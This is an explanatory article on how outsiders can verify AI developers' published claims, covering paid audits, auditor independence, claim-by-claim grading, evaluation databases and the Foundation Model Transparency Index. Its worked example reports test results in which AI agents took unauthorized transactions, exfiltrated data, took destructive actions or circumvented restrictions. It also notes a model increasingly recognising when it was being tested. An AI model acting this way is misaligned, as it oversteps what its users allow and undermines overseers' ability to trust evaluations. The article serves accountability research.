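# Checking AI developers' transparency claims without a paid audit

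## What is being checked, and by whom

AI developers usually release a new model with a system card (some companies call it a model card), which describes the model's abilities, the tests they ran, the risks they found and the safeguards they added. They also publish information in technical reports, blog posts, safety policies and legal filings. A disclosure is anything of this sort that a developer publishes about a model or about its own practices, and a claim is any statement in a disclosure that could turn out to be true or false.

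Readers mostly have to take disclosures on trust, because the company that wrote them also holds most of the evidence. In a paid audit, the developer hires an outside firm to examine its claims, usually with access to material the public never sees. Governments can also check claims. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and twelve co-authors, 2026) explains that under SB 53, a law California passed in 2025, companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and government bodies have the power to verify what the companies say. Academics, journalists, nonprofit groups and others whom the developer does not pay can test claims against whatever evidence they can get, such as the text of the disclosure, the product itself, a downloadable copy of the model or a court record.

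### Five kinds of claim

Developers' claims can be sorted by the evidence that would settle them. The most familiar claims are test scores. In its March 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI reported that the model scored around the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam. Other claims describe a model's properties, such as its size, how much text it can take in at once and what it will refuse to do. Meta stated in July 2024 that its largest Llama 3.1 model had 405 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Claims about training inputs cover the data, computing power and human labor that went into a model. Meta said it trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) from publicly available sources.

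Claims about safety practice concern what people at the company do, or promise to do, to manage risk. In early December 2026 the White House published promises of this kind by SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. Each company committed to form an internal team to monitor model safety and to hire an external auditor by 31 December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). Nobody can judge whether the companies kept these promises until that deadline.

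The remaining claims concern use after release, meaning who uses a model, for what, and with what harm. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a group it judged to be working for the Chinese state had used its coding tool, Claude Code, in attempts to break into about thirty organizations. Anthropic holds the account logs behind that report.

### Disclosed, checkable, true

Discussions of transparency often run three questions together. Did the developer disclose something? Could an outsider check it? Is it true?

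Meta disclosed both Llama figures, but outsiders can directly check only the parameter count. Meta released the model with open weights, meaning that anyone can download the trained parameters and count them. Outsiders cannot count the training tokens this way because Meta did not publish the training data. The token figure may well be accurate, but outsiders have much less reason to be sure of it.

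Outsiders can also check some things that a developer never disclosed. A researcher with an ordinary account can measure how often a chatbot refuses medical questions, whether or not its system card mentions the subject. A company can also disclose a lot of information that is wrong. Projects such as the Foundation Model Transparency Index score developers on how much they publish, so a high score is evidence of disclosure but weak evidence of anything else, including whether the disclosures are accurate.

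Outsiders can only partly check the promise to hire auditors. They will be able to see whether each company names an auditor in time, but they won't learn from the name what the auditor was allowed to examine. Stan also notes that the pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish.

Interest in whether AI developers' claims can be checked, as distinct from whether their intentions are good, goes back to *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, a report published in April 2020. Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) observed that more than 80 AI organizations had published ethics principles, but outsiders were poorly placed to tell whether the organizations followed them. They wanted developers to make "verifiable claims", meaning falsifiable statements that evidence and argument can make more or less likely. They proposed ten mechanisms to support such claims, including third-party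 auditing, bounties for people who find flaws, precise measurement of the computing power a project uses, and public funding for computing so that academics could test industry's results. They also conceded that some important claims cannot be verified, and they left open who should pay for audits.

### What a paid audit offers

A company's own staff know its systems best, but they may judge themselves less strictly than an outsider would. This is the usual reason to use an auditor. An auditor's basic task is to check whether a system's processes, controls and performance are "as claimed", in the wording of NTIA's *Independent Evaluations* (2024), a US government paper.

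An auditor gets access that other outsiders lack. Depending on the contract, the auditor may read internal risk assessments and test logs, query versions of the model with the safeguards switched off, and interview staff. The contract also sets the audit's scope, so readers can know which systems and risks the auditor examined. The auditor then issues an opinion under its own name. In financial auditing, the lead auditor signs the opinion personally and is answerable for it, but AI auditing has no settled equivalent yet.

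Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue that no amount of publication can replace this kind of access. They define frontier AI as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the state of the art. They note that companies have good reason to keep much of the relevant detail secret, because a full account of how their safeguards work would help people break them. Readers can seldom tell from what companies do publish the exact conditions of a test, whether the result carries over to real use, or whether somebody softened or withheld a bad finding. Testing the public product also doesn't cover systems that developers run only internally, or versions with fewer guardrails that they give to selected customers.

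Several of the paper's authors work at organizations that assess AI companies and would presumably do more of that work under their proposal. I think most critics would grant that the argument about secrecy is sound regardless of who makes it, but the authors acknowledge limits. The argument concerns models whose weights stay private, and only part of it applies to open weights. The authors also accept that assessments based on public material have value and are easier to carry out in large numbers.

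Audits vary widely in depth, so Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves. They give only loose estimates of the costs.

| Level | Length | What the auditor can use | What can still escape the auditor | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off; written statements from the company; a few internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems or training runs; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
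| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | A partial view of the model's workings; samples of training and test logs; records of computing use; interviews across the company | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample; sustained concealment; undisclosed training runs | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full model internals and training data; authority to examine any system or decision | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself; compromised hardware suppliers | Several million dollars a year |
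| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs; hardware inspection; unannounced visits; several independent audit teams | Evasion techniques that nobody has foreseen; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography | Several million dollars a year |

The step from AAL-1 to AAL-2 matters most for now. An AAL-1 auditor might report finding no evidence, in three weeks of testing, that a system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. An AAL-2 auditor could also report that they re-ran the company's own evaluations and confirmed that staff followed the release procedure. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible.

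The cheapest paid audit costs several hundred thousand dollars, largely accepts the company's statements without verifying them, and cannot detect intentional concealment. In some other industries it would not count as an audit. The auditor can still learn more than an unpaid outsider with a public account, mainly by turning off the safety filters and comparing versions of the model. The two are about equally unable to detect hidden training runs or systems that the company has not mentioned.

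### Why people look for alternatives

Most outsiders could not commission an audit of an AI developer even if they could afford one, because only the developer can grant the access an auditor would need. A customer or journalist who doubts a claim has to wait for the company to decide that an audit is worthwhile.

Confidentiality limits what readers can learn from audits and assessments. Developers and assessors generally work under individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. Brundage and colleagues found that system cards often mention outside evaluators but give little detail about their methods and sometimes don't name them. Google DeepMind, for example, frequently refers to third-party assessment but does not identify the assessors. A mention of "external testing" in a system card could mean months of work or a few days of testing through a public interface.

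There are also few audits to read. According to the same authors, frontier AI auditing as they define it did not yet exist as of December 2025, though a handful of early assessments had reached AAL-1. They estimated that the specialist workforce was probably only a few hundred full-time people worldwide. In September 2026, Krywko reported in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that there was still no standard for what a rigorous AI audit involves. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs expertise matching each role on the development team. Meanwhile, demand is rising. Besides the December pledges, OpenAI has endorsed a plan that would make third-party safety reviews compulsory, CBS News reported in *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

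### Four parts of independence

The other common objection to paid audits is that the auditor depends on its client. People who raise it usually mean the fee, but a developer can also influence a checker by setting the scope, granting access, and controlling publication.

The risk of auditors depending on their clients' fees is well known from accounting. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard as examples of what can go wrong when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. Some rules in other fields treat a client as a threat to an audit firm's independence once it supplies 10% or 15% of the firm's annual fees. A firm that specializes in auditing frontier AI would struggle to stay below those limits because there are so few frontier developers. Payment by insurers, a regulator-run fund, or an industry levy might reduce this dependence, but there is little evidence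 so far on how well these arrangements work.

Even an honest audit can tell us little if its scope is too narrow. A 2021 New York City law requires audits of AI hiring tools, but its scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behavior much, according to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026). Audits of frontier developers could have the same problem. An auditor may correctly find that a company's flagship product is under good control but never examine a riskier internal model.

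Developers decide when assessors get access and how much they can examine. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), an industry body's account of its members' practices, acknowledges this and lists providing only the minimum information necessary as one element of a good assessment. Most evaluators can only send questions to a model and read its answers. Those who get more access will want it again for the next model, so they have a reason to stay on good terms with the developer.

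Control over publication is harder to see from outside. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. At Anthropic, they would have access comparable to that of its own risk teams and the right to publish their findings. The company could redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary material, but could not remove a finding just because it was unfavorable. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko that redactions would be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one". She has a point, since "proprietary" is a broad word and Anthropic would decide what it covers.

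Taking no money from developers removes only the first of these ties. METR, for example, is a nonprofit that studies the most advanced AI systems. It is funded mainly by donations, accepts no funding from AI companies, and turns down gifts from employees of frontier developers. But it uses large amounts of model time that the companies provide for free, and its assessments of unreleased models depend on access that the companies choose to give. That access comes with secrecy. METR's *How We Protect Confidential Information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted end, only the researchers directly involved know which developer's model they are testing, and they refer to it by a codename.

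For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR tested internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and reviewed non-public evidence. The companies could approve which of that evidence appeared in the public version, but they had no editorial control. METR could therefore write the conclusions it wanted, but readers cannot always see the evidence for them. People disagree about whether to call such work an audit. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of an Anthropic risk report among the first AAL-1 audits, but METR said in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* that it had not intended to claim to have audited anything.

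Outsiders without special access have more freedom over what they test and publish, but they may still need the developer's cooperation. Anyone who tests a model through the company's ordinary paid interface must work within its usage limits. Providers sometimes substitute a weaker version without notice when their servers are busy. Security researchers may also have to break the terms of use to do their work. Downloaded weights and public records carry much less of this risk, because the developer cannot quietly change or withdraw a file that other people already hold.

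## Splitting a disclosure into claims and judging which can be checked

Anyone can begin checking a developer's claims by reading its disclosures closely, which takes only time and shows which claims are worth the expense of a test. The reading has to be methodical because developers write launch posts and system cards as continuous prose, and one sentence may combine a measurement with the company's interpretation of it.

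### Five steps

The first step is to write out each claim separately. For example, the overview of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which the company published with the model on September 3, states that "GPT-6 Astra is better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol", an earlier model. "Aligned" here roughly means that the model does what people intend and stays within its authority, which nobody can measure directly. The same paragraph also makes a narrower claim that in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks from inside OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as GPT-5.6 Sol. A checker should record these as two claims, because the narrow one could be accurate even if the broad one is wrong, and note that OpenAI offers the narrow claim as evidence for the broad one.

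The next step is to copy the sentence exactly, note its date and location, and save the page, because developers revise their documents. OpenAI updated the GPT-6 Astra card on three days in its first month. On September 22 it corrected the model's scores on HealthBench, a test of answers to medical questions, because it had misconfigured the original runs. Anyone trying to reproduce the first scores would have been working from numbers OpenAI had since replaced. The checker also needs to record what vague terms such as "harmful" or "robust" mean. If the developer defines a term somewhere in the document, the checker writes the definition beside the claim. If not, the checker lists the readings that seem possible.

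The next step is to list what an outsider would need to test the claim again. A reproduction repeats the developer's procedure, while a replication tests the same claim with a different one. To reproduce a score, an outsider needs the same model version, questions, prompts, settings, scoring rule and scaffold (the software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions during a test). To replicate a result, the outsider needs only access to the model and a claim clear enough for someone else to design a fair test of it.

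The fourth step is to mark which of these items are missing, and why. Sometimes the developer has left out a setting, and an email might be enough to get it. In other cases the developer describes the item but keeps it private. For instance, OpenAI builds some of its safety tests from difficult conversations that real users had with its products, which it has obvious reasons not to publish.

The last step is to grade whether an outsider could check the claim, which is separate from whether the claim is true. Three grades are enough for most purposes. A claim is reproducible if an outsider could run the developer's test today, replicable if an outsider could only test it some other way, and uncheckable if neither is possible. Because the grades involve judgment, it helps to have two people grade separately and compare.

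### A worked example

On November 17, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol. One safety result in the launch post, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, was that the new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. This is two claims, one about each model. The claim about GPT-6.2 Astra will serve as an example.

OpenAI had described a test of this kind in September, in the GPT-6 Astra card. The company may have changed the test since then, so that description doesn't establish for certain what the November claim means. But it shows what sort of answers to look for and how much they matter.

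#### Which model version?

The name "GPT-6.2 Astra" doesn't fully specify how the model was run, because customers can choose how much effort it spends on a task. Willison (2026), in *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*, had it draw a pelican on a bicycle at three effort levels. The drawing cost about 12 cents at "high" and 89 cents at "max". A model that does that much more work on a task may also behave differently while doing it.

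The model's instructions matter too. In September OpenAI tested each model with and without a confirmation policy, a set of instructions about when to stop and get the user's approval. The share of tasks that ended in what OpenAI calls a misaligned outcome changed considerably:

| Setup | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the confirmation policy | 18.8% | 3.4% | 82% |
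| With the confirmation policy (the default for users) | 8.0% | 3.0% | 63% |

"Fewer improper actions" is true in both rows, but the improvement is much smaller in the setup that customers get by default. OpenAI gave a third figure in *GPT‑6 Astra*, a September post for businesses, where it said the model produced unintended outcomes 89% less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI ran that test on an internal benchmark during training, so the figure may come from a different test or an earlier version of the model. The post doesn't give the underlying rates, so the fall could be from 50% to 5.5% or from 1% to 0.11%, a difference that would matter to a business.

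#### Which tasks?

The September test put the model in simulated applications for messaging, email, web browsing, project management and sales. OpenAI deliberately made the tasks adversarial, with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, but gave each one a safe route to completion. Because the tasks were adversarial, the percentages don't estimate how often the model misbehaves in an ordinary office. An outsider could build a similar test from this description, but would need the task files to rebuild the same one.

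#### What counts as improper?

OpenAI sorted the bad outcomes into seven categories:

- unauthorized transactions
- data exfiltration (sending data somewhere it should not go)
- destructive actions
- service disruption
- weakened security
- unauthorized external communication
- circumvented restrictions

These categories are reasonable, but OpenAI doesn't explain beside the table which tasks each rate covers. Without the confirmation policy, GPT-6 Astra's rate for unauthorized transactions was 6.8%, twice its overall rate of 3.4%. That is impossible if both rates cover the same tasks, because every unauthorized transaction would also count toward the overall rate. Presumably OpenAI calculated each category's rate only over the tasks that tested for that kind of action. It also doesn't say there who or what judged the outcomes, though a language model did so in other tests in the same card.

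#### Compared with what?

The natural baseline for the November claim is GPT-6 Astra, the previous flagship, but it has more than one set of scores. OpenAI revised some of its alignment tests in September and added GPT-6 Astra's results on the new versions in an appendix. OpenAI also warns that its comparison figures for older models may come from later versions of those models than the ones it first released. A fair comparison requires testing both models on the same version of the test under the same conditions.

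It also helps to compare what a company says about the same result in different places. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a blog review of the new system card, lists the card's main safety findings. One is that both new models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, particularly those involving agentic work, in which a model carries out tasks by itself with tools. Simulated office work seems to belong in that group. The finding of "similar" performance and the launch post's claim of "fewer improper actions" can both be true if the improvement was small or the workplace test was an exception. A reader who saw only the launch post would probably imagine a larger improvement.

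#### Over how many runs?

Sample size matters most when the rates are already low. Suppose OpenAI had run 200 tasks and seen seven bad outcomes, a rate of 3.5%. The 95% confidence interval for the true rate would be about 1.7% to 7%. With 2,000 tasks and 70 bad outcomes, it would narrow to between 2.8% and 4.4%. If a new model halved a rate of 3.4%, a tester would need roughly 1,300 runs of each model to have a good chance of detecting the change. Repeating the same few tasks would provide less evidence than running that many different ones. OpenAI did not give the number of tasks or runs with its workplace results in September.

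OpenAI did give the counts for its coding simulation. It took 54,218 past tasks, had GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol continue from the same point in each, and used an automated monitor to rate misbehavior on a scale from 0 to 4. Astra received 34 flags at level 3 or above, and Sol received 73. A reader can use those counts to confirm the company's figure of 53% fewer flags and to work out that chance alone would very rarely produce so large a gap. Outsiders can see how much evidence there is, but they can't reproduce the simulation because the tasks come from OpenAI's internal work.

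#### The grade

The November claim is uncheckable from its wording alone. The next place to look is OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on the day of the launch, where any missing details a checker finds can raise the claim's grade. Documentation as full as September's would make the claim replicable. An outsider could build a simulated office, define improper actions in advance, and run GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra through the same tasks with the same settings. A better result for GPT-6.2 Astra would support OpenAI's claim without confirming its exact figures. The claim would be reproducible only with the original tasks and scoring rules.

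Even a perfect reproduction would leave doubt about what the result means, because a model that recognizes a simulated office as a test may behave better there than in a real one. Mowshowitz also relays OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of knowing when it was being tested. In the September card, OpenAI suggested treating tests in which a model reasons about how it will be graded much like tests whose questions the model saw during training.

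### How many claims pass

Two papers from workshops at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) graded larger sets of claims this way. In *From Claim to Check*, Chaudhury assessed whether readers could validate each of 61 claims, drawn from 16 public documents by 12 developers, using only the information released alongside it. The rubric's six fields covered what someone would need to reproduce the claim. Only 21% of the claims (about 13) were directly verifiable.

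The most common problems were ambiguous wording, incomplete descriptions of the test procedure, and lack of access to the developer's test environment. Developers could fix the first two with little effort by writing more carefully, usually without revealing secrets. The third is harder to fix because they may have to release private tasks or software.

Mahule's *From Claims to Compliance* graded 412 claims about safety, evaluation and alignment from 68 model cards on Hugging Face, where anyone can post a model, and 24 reports by HELM, a Stanford project that runs many models through the same tests. It used a three-point scale based on the policy work of the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries. 38.1% of the claims were well supported, about 42% were in the middle, and 20.1% were unsubstantiated. Safety claims did worst, with 26.3% well supported and 28.1% unsubstantiated.

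Mahule's figure is nearly twice Chaudhury's, but the two can't be used to compare how checkable the claims were, because the rubrics measure different things. A developer can support a claim well, with a clear explanation and detailed results, without releasing what an outsider would need to repeat the test. The documents also differ, since Mahule's sample includes reports by independent testers, while Chaudhury looked at developers' own disclosures.

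The samples also limit the precision of the figures. Mahule gives an uncertainty range of 33.5% to 42.8% for the share of well-supported claims. Chaudhury's 21% comes from only 61 claims, so the equivalent range would be roughly 13% to 33%, even assuming the claims were a random sample of what developers publish. Chaudhury describes the study as a proof of concept, which seems right. Still, both studies found that most claims fell short of the top grade, and only a very unlucky choice of documents would produce that result if most published claims were easy to check.

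### Evaluation Cards

Grading by hand is slow, and developers and independent testers publish test scores by the thousand. In June Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *EVALUATION CARDS*, introduced a system that automates part of the job for scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. It covers 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 reported results from 30 organizations. (The paper's abstract gives 101,843 results and its main text 101,955, a small example of why a checker should note where a number came from.)

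#### Where the information comes from

The results come from Every Eval Ever, a shared format and public collection for records of test runs. Each record can include the score, the settings, and whether the model's developer or someone else ran the test. Scores reported by the developer are called first-party, and scores reported by anyone else are called third-party. Contributors can convert results automatically from several widely used testing programs, and other results come from public leaderboards.

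A second project, Auto-BenchmarkCards, supplies the benchmark descriptions. Its software gathers information from catalogs, Hugging Face pages and research papers, uses a language model to assemble it into a standard description, and checks the description for factual consistency. Two public model catalogs supply details such as each model's release date, its size and whether its weights are open.

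These sources often use different names for the same thing, so one model's records might appear under "gpt-4", "gpt-4-0613" and "OpenAI GPT-4". Evaluation Cards matches the names so that the results can be compared side by side. It also traces each score to the exact part of the benchmark that produced it. If someone reports that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on MATH, a well-known set of mathematics problems, the system traces that score to the company Artificial Analysis's run of MATH-500, a smaller version of the test. Another tester's score on the full MATH would be a different measurement, even though a table might list both under "MATH".

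To decide what a good report should contain, Reuel and colleagues extracted 730 recommendations from 52 papers on AI testing. Two reviewers classified the recommendations independently and agreed closely. The team also interviewed engineers, testers and policy staff. The resulting framework covers a test from its goals to its later maintenance. The system checks the parts of the framework for which published documents usually contain evidence.

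#### The four signals

Evaluation Cards summarizes the state of the evidence in four signals. It doesn't assign letter grades or rank developers.

| Signal | What it tells the reader | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Whether the record includes the minimum settings for running the test again | The minimum leaves out the hardware and the random seed, which fixes the chance element in a run |
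| Reporting completeness | How many of 28 items of information about the benchmark are available | It counts whether information is present, not whether the test is any good |
| Provenance | Who reported the score, and what known risks come with the benchmark | It relies on testers to describe their own relationship to the developer |
| Comparability | Whether scores from different setups or testers differ by more than 5% | It uses the same cutoff for every test and ignores chance variation |

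The minimum for the reproducibility signal is low enough that a result could meet it and still be hard to reproduce. For an ordinary test, it requires only the temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into the model's answers, and the maximum number of tokens the model may produce. For an agentic test, it also requires a record of the software that ran the test, the evaluation plan, and the limits on the run.

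#### What the database shows

Few results meet even this minimum. Reuel and colleagues grouped the scores into 50,461 results, each a distinct combination of model, benchmark and metric. Of these, 96.5% lacked at least one required setting; 95.6% lacked the token limit and 93.9% lacked the temperature. Results from agentic tests never included the evaluation plan or the limits.

Developers documented their benchmark scores less completely than third parties did. In 180 cases, the database had scores for the same model on the same benchmark from both the developer and a third party. Third parties had filled in 16.6% of the basic fields on average, and developers had filled in 0.0%.

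A field may be blank because the tester withheld the setting, never recorded it, or reported it in an appendix that nobody copied into the database. Some developers also don't let customers set the temperature of certain models, so there may be nothing to report. The 0.0% figure for developers probably partly reflects how their scores reached the database. But readers are still worse off if they have to search appendices for a setting instead of finding it beside the score, and the gap between 0.0% and 16.6% matters less than how low both figures are.

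The median benchmark had only 10.7% of the 28 completeness items. Many of the blanks may reflect the limits of Auto-BenchmarkCards rather than poor documentation by the benchmarks' creators, because the project had matching descriptions for only 211 of the 635 benchmarks.

#### Who reports the scores

Of 49,865 pairings of a model with a benchmark, 98.2% had scores from only one source. Developer-only reporting was most common for agentic benchmarks, at 15.1%, and general ones, at 12.5%, and was 0.8% for safety benchmarks. So most of the single sources were third parties, such as leaderboard operators.

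The two studies probably looked at different kinds of evidence, which would explain why the figure for safety is low even though Mahule found safety claims the hardest to verify. Independent researchers often run public safety benchmarks, and the database includes their results. But many safety claims in system cards rest on private tests, such as OpenAI's workplace simulation, that no outsider can run.

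In 181 groups of results, different organizations reported the same metric, so their scores can be compared directly. The scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of these groups (51.9%). Reuel and colleagues also give a much lower figure for disagreement, 7.2%, because they divide by a different total. That total covers every pairing of a model and benchmark with more than one reporting party, about 900 in all. The 51.9% figure is more useful for judging how far to trust a score that only one organization has reported, though it comes from a small and probably unrepresentative set of results.

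Some of the disagreement is chance. If a model has an 80% chance of answering each question correctly, and two people each give it the same 100-question test, their scores will differ by more than five points about a third of the time, even if both run the test correctly. On a test of 10,000 questions, a gap that size would almost never happen by chance. The 5% cutoff is the same for both tests, so a flag on a short test may mean very little. Differences in prompts, scaffolds and settings can also produce gaps, even when neither tester made a mistake. A flag is a reason to look at how each tester ran the test.

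### What developers leave out

Splitting a disclosure into claims can only reveal problems with the things a developer chose to mention. A checker should also keep a list of subjects that the disclosure ought to cover and doesn't. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, did this for the effects of AI models on society. They examined 186 reports that developers released with their models and 248 sources that came out afterward, of which 211 were entirely the work of third parties. In each one they looked for seven subjects:

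- bias and stereotypes
- handling of sensitive content
- unequal performance for different groups of people
- environmental costs
- privacy
- financial costs
- the working conditions of people who prepare data and moderate content

Developers' reporting on these subjects was sparse and often superficial, and their reporting on bias and environmental impact had declined over time. Third parties covered bias, harmful content and unequal performance more widely and more rigorously. Part of the difference in rigor may come from how the researchers selected sources, because they generally required third-party papers to be peer reviewed but accepted blog posts and press releases from developers. The pattern is still plausible, because anyone who can send questions to a model can test its answers for bias. Outsiders can therefore make up for a developer's silence on that subject.

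Outsiders can't check every claim. Only the developer can say with authority where the training data came from, what the model cost, which computers it ran on, or how much the content moderators earned. In interviews, developers told researchers that they gave such disclosures low priority unless they helped sell the product or a rule required them. If one of these subjects is missing, a checker can do little except record the gap and ask the developer about it.

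The same is true of much of the information needed to reproduce a test. In the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, only 2 of 13 companies released the code and prompts for their capability tests, one released them for its risk tests, and none released them for tests of mitigations, the safeguards meant to reduce those risks. The lack of material on mitigation tests is a problem because a company's case for releasing a powerful model often depends on its safeguards working.

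None of the 13 disclosed train-test overlap, the share of a test's questions that also appeared in the model's training data. If a question was in the training data, the model may reproduce a memorized answer, and its score will then overstate how well it can handle new questions. Running the test again won't reveal the problem, because the model will produce the memorized answers again. A claim can therefore be fully reproducible and still mislead readers about a model's ability.

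### What a checkable claim states

Developers could avoid many of these problems by adding a few details to their claims. With invented numbers, a better version of OpenAI's workplace claim might be: "On version 2 of our workplace test, gpt-6.2-astra caused an unauthorized or harmful outcome in 48 of 2,400 runs, compared with 72 of 2,400 for gpt-6-astra. Both models ran at maximum effort with the default confirmation policy. The test has 400 tasks, and each model attempted every task six times." This version is only two sentences longer and reveals nothing that would help an attacker. It could link to the remaining details.

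A checkable claim about a test result states:

- the exact model version, its effort level, and any safeguards or special instructions in force
- the version of the test, with the tasks themselves or, if they must stay private, a description and some samples
- the prompts, scaffold and settings
- the rule for scoring an outcome, and who or what applied it
- the baseline, with its score on the same version of the test
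- the number of different tasks, the number of runs, and the raw counts
- the train-test overlap, and any signs that the model knew it was taking a test
- who ran the test, and when

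## Reading a transparency index

A transparency index is a coarser but quicker way to check developers' transparency than grading every sentence they publish. A group of outsiders draws up a list of yes-or-no questions, called indicators, looks for each developer's answers, and adds up the points. Researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT run the best-known one, the Foundation Model Transparency Index. (A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that people adapt to many uses.) *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies and found an average of 40.69 points out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier. The team announced the result in *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (Stanford HAI, 2025).

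This third edition came out in December 2025 and still appears to be the latest a year later, although Wan and colleagues also published the paper in a journal in 2026. The scores describe what companies disclosed in 2025 about models they have since replaced, such as Claude 4, o3 and Grok 3.

### From 100 questions to a score

The 100 indicators fall into three domains. The 34 upstream indicators cover what went into a model, including data, human labor and computing power. The 30 model indicators cover the model's properties, the tests the company ran, the safeguards it added and how it released the model. The 36 downstream indicators cover who uses the model, what rules govern its use and what the company does when something goes wrong. Each indicator has a definition, notes on what would satisfy it and an example of a good answer.

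In late April 2025 the team asked 23 companies to write a report answering all 100 questions about their flagship model. Seven agreed, and had four to six weeks to do it. The team wrote reports for six more companies that it considered too important to leave out, using the companies' websites, model cards, papers and filings with regulators. It did not score the rest, which included Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia. One company refused because it said this kind of transparency didn't suit firms that sell to other businesses, but the three highest scorers were all firms that do so.

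Two team members independently scored each indicator for each company, then discussed their disagreements until they settled on a score. The team sent the results to all 13 companies, including those that had not written a report, and gave them a week for a first response. After long email exchanges and meetings with many of them, the team set the final scores.

| Company | Model | Score | Who wrote the report |
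|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Granite 3.3 | 95 | Company |
| Writer | Palmyra X5 | 72 | Company |
| AI21 Labs | Jamba 1.6 | 66 | Company |
| Anthropic | Claude 4 | 46 | Index team |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 | 41 | Company |
| Amazon | Nova Premier | 39 | Company |
| OpenAI | o3 | 35 | Company |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1 | 32 | Index team |
| Meta | Llama 4 | 31 | Company |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3 | 26 | Index team |
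| Mistral | Medium 3 | 18 | Index team |
| Midjourney | Midjourney V7 | 14 | Index team |
| xAI | Grok 3 | 14 | Index team |

The paper gives two different scores for Anthropic (43 and 46) and for Meta (28 and 31), so a score quoted from it may not be the final one. The higher scores must be final, because no other combination produces the published average of 40.69. Meta's 31 also matches the index's results page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which shows Meta falling 29 points from its 2024 score of 60.

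Companies disclosed least about what went into their models. They averaged 9.2 of the 34 upstream points, and IBM raised that average a lot by earning all 34. Midjourney and Mistral earned none. The weakest topic was the properties of the training data, such as its size and mix of languages, where companies earned 15% of the available points and eight of them earned nothing. Scores for usage data (25%) and computing power (26%) were not much better. Companies did best on documents they already write for customers and lawyers. All 13 published terms of use and a log of changes to the model.

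### What a point means

A company earns a point by publishing an answer that meets the indicator's criteria. Scorers don't test whether the answer is true, and for many indicators no outsider could. For example, one indicator is whether the company discloses what its model cost to build. Only IBM and Writer earned that point. IBM estimated $10 million for a Granite model, including $4 million for data processing, and Writer put its model's cost at around $7–8 million. Wan and colleagues say that outsiders would find the cost very hard to estimate. IBM's point shows that it has made a specific statement, which someone might later compare with its accounts.

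A developer can earn some points without disclosing the information they cover. A developer that rents its computers may not know how much electricity they used, so the team awards the point if the developer says so and names the company that does know. The team generally also awards the point if a contract forbids the disclosure and the developer explains the contract clearly. This rule is sensible, since it would be unfair to penalize a company for not publishing something it doesn't have, and readers learn whom to ask. But it also lets a developer score high while disclosing very little. Writer earned every point for usage data, and IBM earned four out of five, although no company published detailed statistics on how much people used its flagship model. Writer and IBM had both explained that they lacked information from the businesses that run their models, which is presumably how they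 earned some of those points.

A missing point can mislead readers too. The company may have refused to answer, done nothing worth reporting, or published something that the team didn't find. The written answers often show which of these happened. Anthropic said that the information was proprietary for 27 of the 100 indicators. Google acknowledged that it did not publish the information for 30, and sometimes explained why. For example, it argued that exact figures for computing power could help competitors and attackers work out how it builds its models. Even readers who reject that argument learn that Google has the figures.

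Only about a dozen of the 100 indicators, on a generous count, cover things an outsider could use to run a test, such as weights, code, test prompts, access to the data or free credits for researchers. A company could score in the high eighties without offering any of them. The AI company Writer scored 72 without releasing its weights, training code or what outsiders would need to reproduce its evaluations.

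Companies can also tailor their answers to the scoring. Wan and colleagues included example answers in the 2025 reporting template for the first time, and found that almost every IBM answer copied the format of the example. This was a legitimate use of the examples, which are there to show companies what a useful answer looks like, and IBM also disclosed information on six indicators that no other company satisfied. Still, its score of 95 partly reflects skill at filling in the form. The Stanford center behind the index has partnerships with IBM and Google, which the team states did not affect the scoring.

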